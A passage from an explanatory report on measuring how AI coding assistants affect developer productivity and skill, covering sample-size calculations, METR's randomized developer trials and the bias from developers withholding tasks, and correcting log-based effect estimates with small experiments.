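n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in the Polish colonoscopy study, n is 7.84 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820. A fall half as large would need about 3,400 cases per group.

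These figures treat every case as independent, but cases from the same person tend to have similar results. If each person contributes m cases and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the analyst must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 cases per person and a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises from 820 cases per group to about 2,420, or 61 people per group. Collecting 200 cases per person only reduces this to 45 people per group, so recruiting more people helps far more than collecting more cases from the same people. Fan expects ordinary use to have smaller effects than short experiments do, and recommends planning for samples in the thousands.

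### When people refuse to work without AI

All these designs except the nudge require some people to work without AI for a time, and METR's trials with developers show how difficult that has become. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

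A second trial, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) attribute the trial's unreliable signal mainly to developers who refused to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

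| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 who had been in the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated saving can be much too small if developers hold back tasks from the experiment. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six of a developer's ten tasks and 60% on the other four. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves 30% overall, but if the developer holds back those four, the estimate would be 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer chooses which tasks to include before they are assigned.

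After the assignment, developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used the data to examine how time savings varied across tasks and developers. AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers told METR that they kept the tasks with the largest predicted savings out of the trial. If they did, this difference supports METR's view that the trial underestimates the benefit. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger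 contrast. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%, which is probably too high because it is the largest of 57 noisy estimates.

Even the first trial's result might not have held in other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% fall in task time to a 193% rise.

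METR (2026) lists six alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or set everyone the same task instead of letting developers choose. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would probably lead to more refusals and less precise estimates. The other three options are observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone.

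In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers to different versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the size of these figures, partly because developers in its first trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. It also warns that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

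METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on making the same program run faster, and METR randomised which Claude model they used. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A company could randomise model versions in the same way with few complaints, since nobody would have to give up AI. But the comparison does not measure the benefit of AI over no AI, and if both models erode skill equally, it would not detect the loss.

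### Correcting a log-based model with a small experiment

A company rarely has enough experimental data to estimate effects for every kind of developer and task, but it can use even a small experiment to test, and sometimes correct, the estimates from its usage logs.

In the earlier example of routine and novel tasks, the X-Learner estimated that accepting a suggestion changes quality by −3.3 points on routine tasks and +7.5 on novel ones. The true effects were +5 and −5. Suppose the company now hides the suggestion on a random half of 2,000 new tasks of each type. Developers still accept 40% of the suggestions they see, and seeing but rejecting a suggestion does not affect quality.

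| Task | Effect of showing, predicted from the log | Effect of showing, from the experiment | Effect of accepting, from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | −1.3 | +2.0 | +5 |
| Novel | +3.0 | −2.0 | −5 |

The prediction is the effect of accepting estimated from the logs, multiplied by 0.4 because showing a suggestion leads to acceptance in only 40% of cases. The last column is the instrumental-variable ratio, with the random display as the instrument. With 4,000 tasks and a standard deviation of 15 in quality scores, the ratio's confidence interval is about 1.7 to 8.3 for routine tasks and −8.3 to −1.7 for novel ones. The company would therefore learn that its log-based model has the wrong sign for both types of task.

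The log may still help distinguish between kinds of novel task. Suppose a model fitted to the log covers 25 kinds and estimates an effect of +9.5 points for those in Python and +5.5 for those in Java. The experiment has only about 40 shown and 40 hidden suggestions of each kind, so estimates for each kind from the experiment alone would have intervals of about 16 points either side. But the experiment shows that the log overstates the effect on novel tasks by 12.5 points on average. Subtracting this from both of the model's estimates gives −3 for Python and −7 for Java.

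This correction assumes that the bias is the same for all novel tasks, even though the effect varies. If experienced developers avoid suggestions in Java but not in Python, the corrected estimates will be wrong. In Young and Dillon's Windows data, the log-based estimates were about 10 points too large for one group of devices and 19 for another, so one correction for everyone would have left errors of more than 4 points in both. An analyst can let the correction vary with a few recorded characteristics, but each correction will then be noisier.

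The company should leave some of the experiment's tasks out of the correction and use them to test it. On these tasks, it can run Imai's check of whether groups with higher predicted effects actually benefit more. It also needs to repeat the experiment when the model or the users change. Continuing to hide a random 1% of suggestions would provide 10,000 new test cases for every million suggestions, with little effect on any one developer.

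Correcting a log-based estimate of deskilling takes longer, because each observation in the experiment is one person's history over several months. The company would need to randomise when people start using the assistant and then test their skill without it. With 100 early starters, 100 late starters and test scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, the confidence interval for the average effect on skill would be about plus or minus 4 points. That could reveal a large error in the log-based average, but comparisons between kinds of developer would be much less precise.
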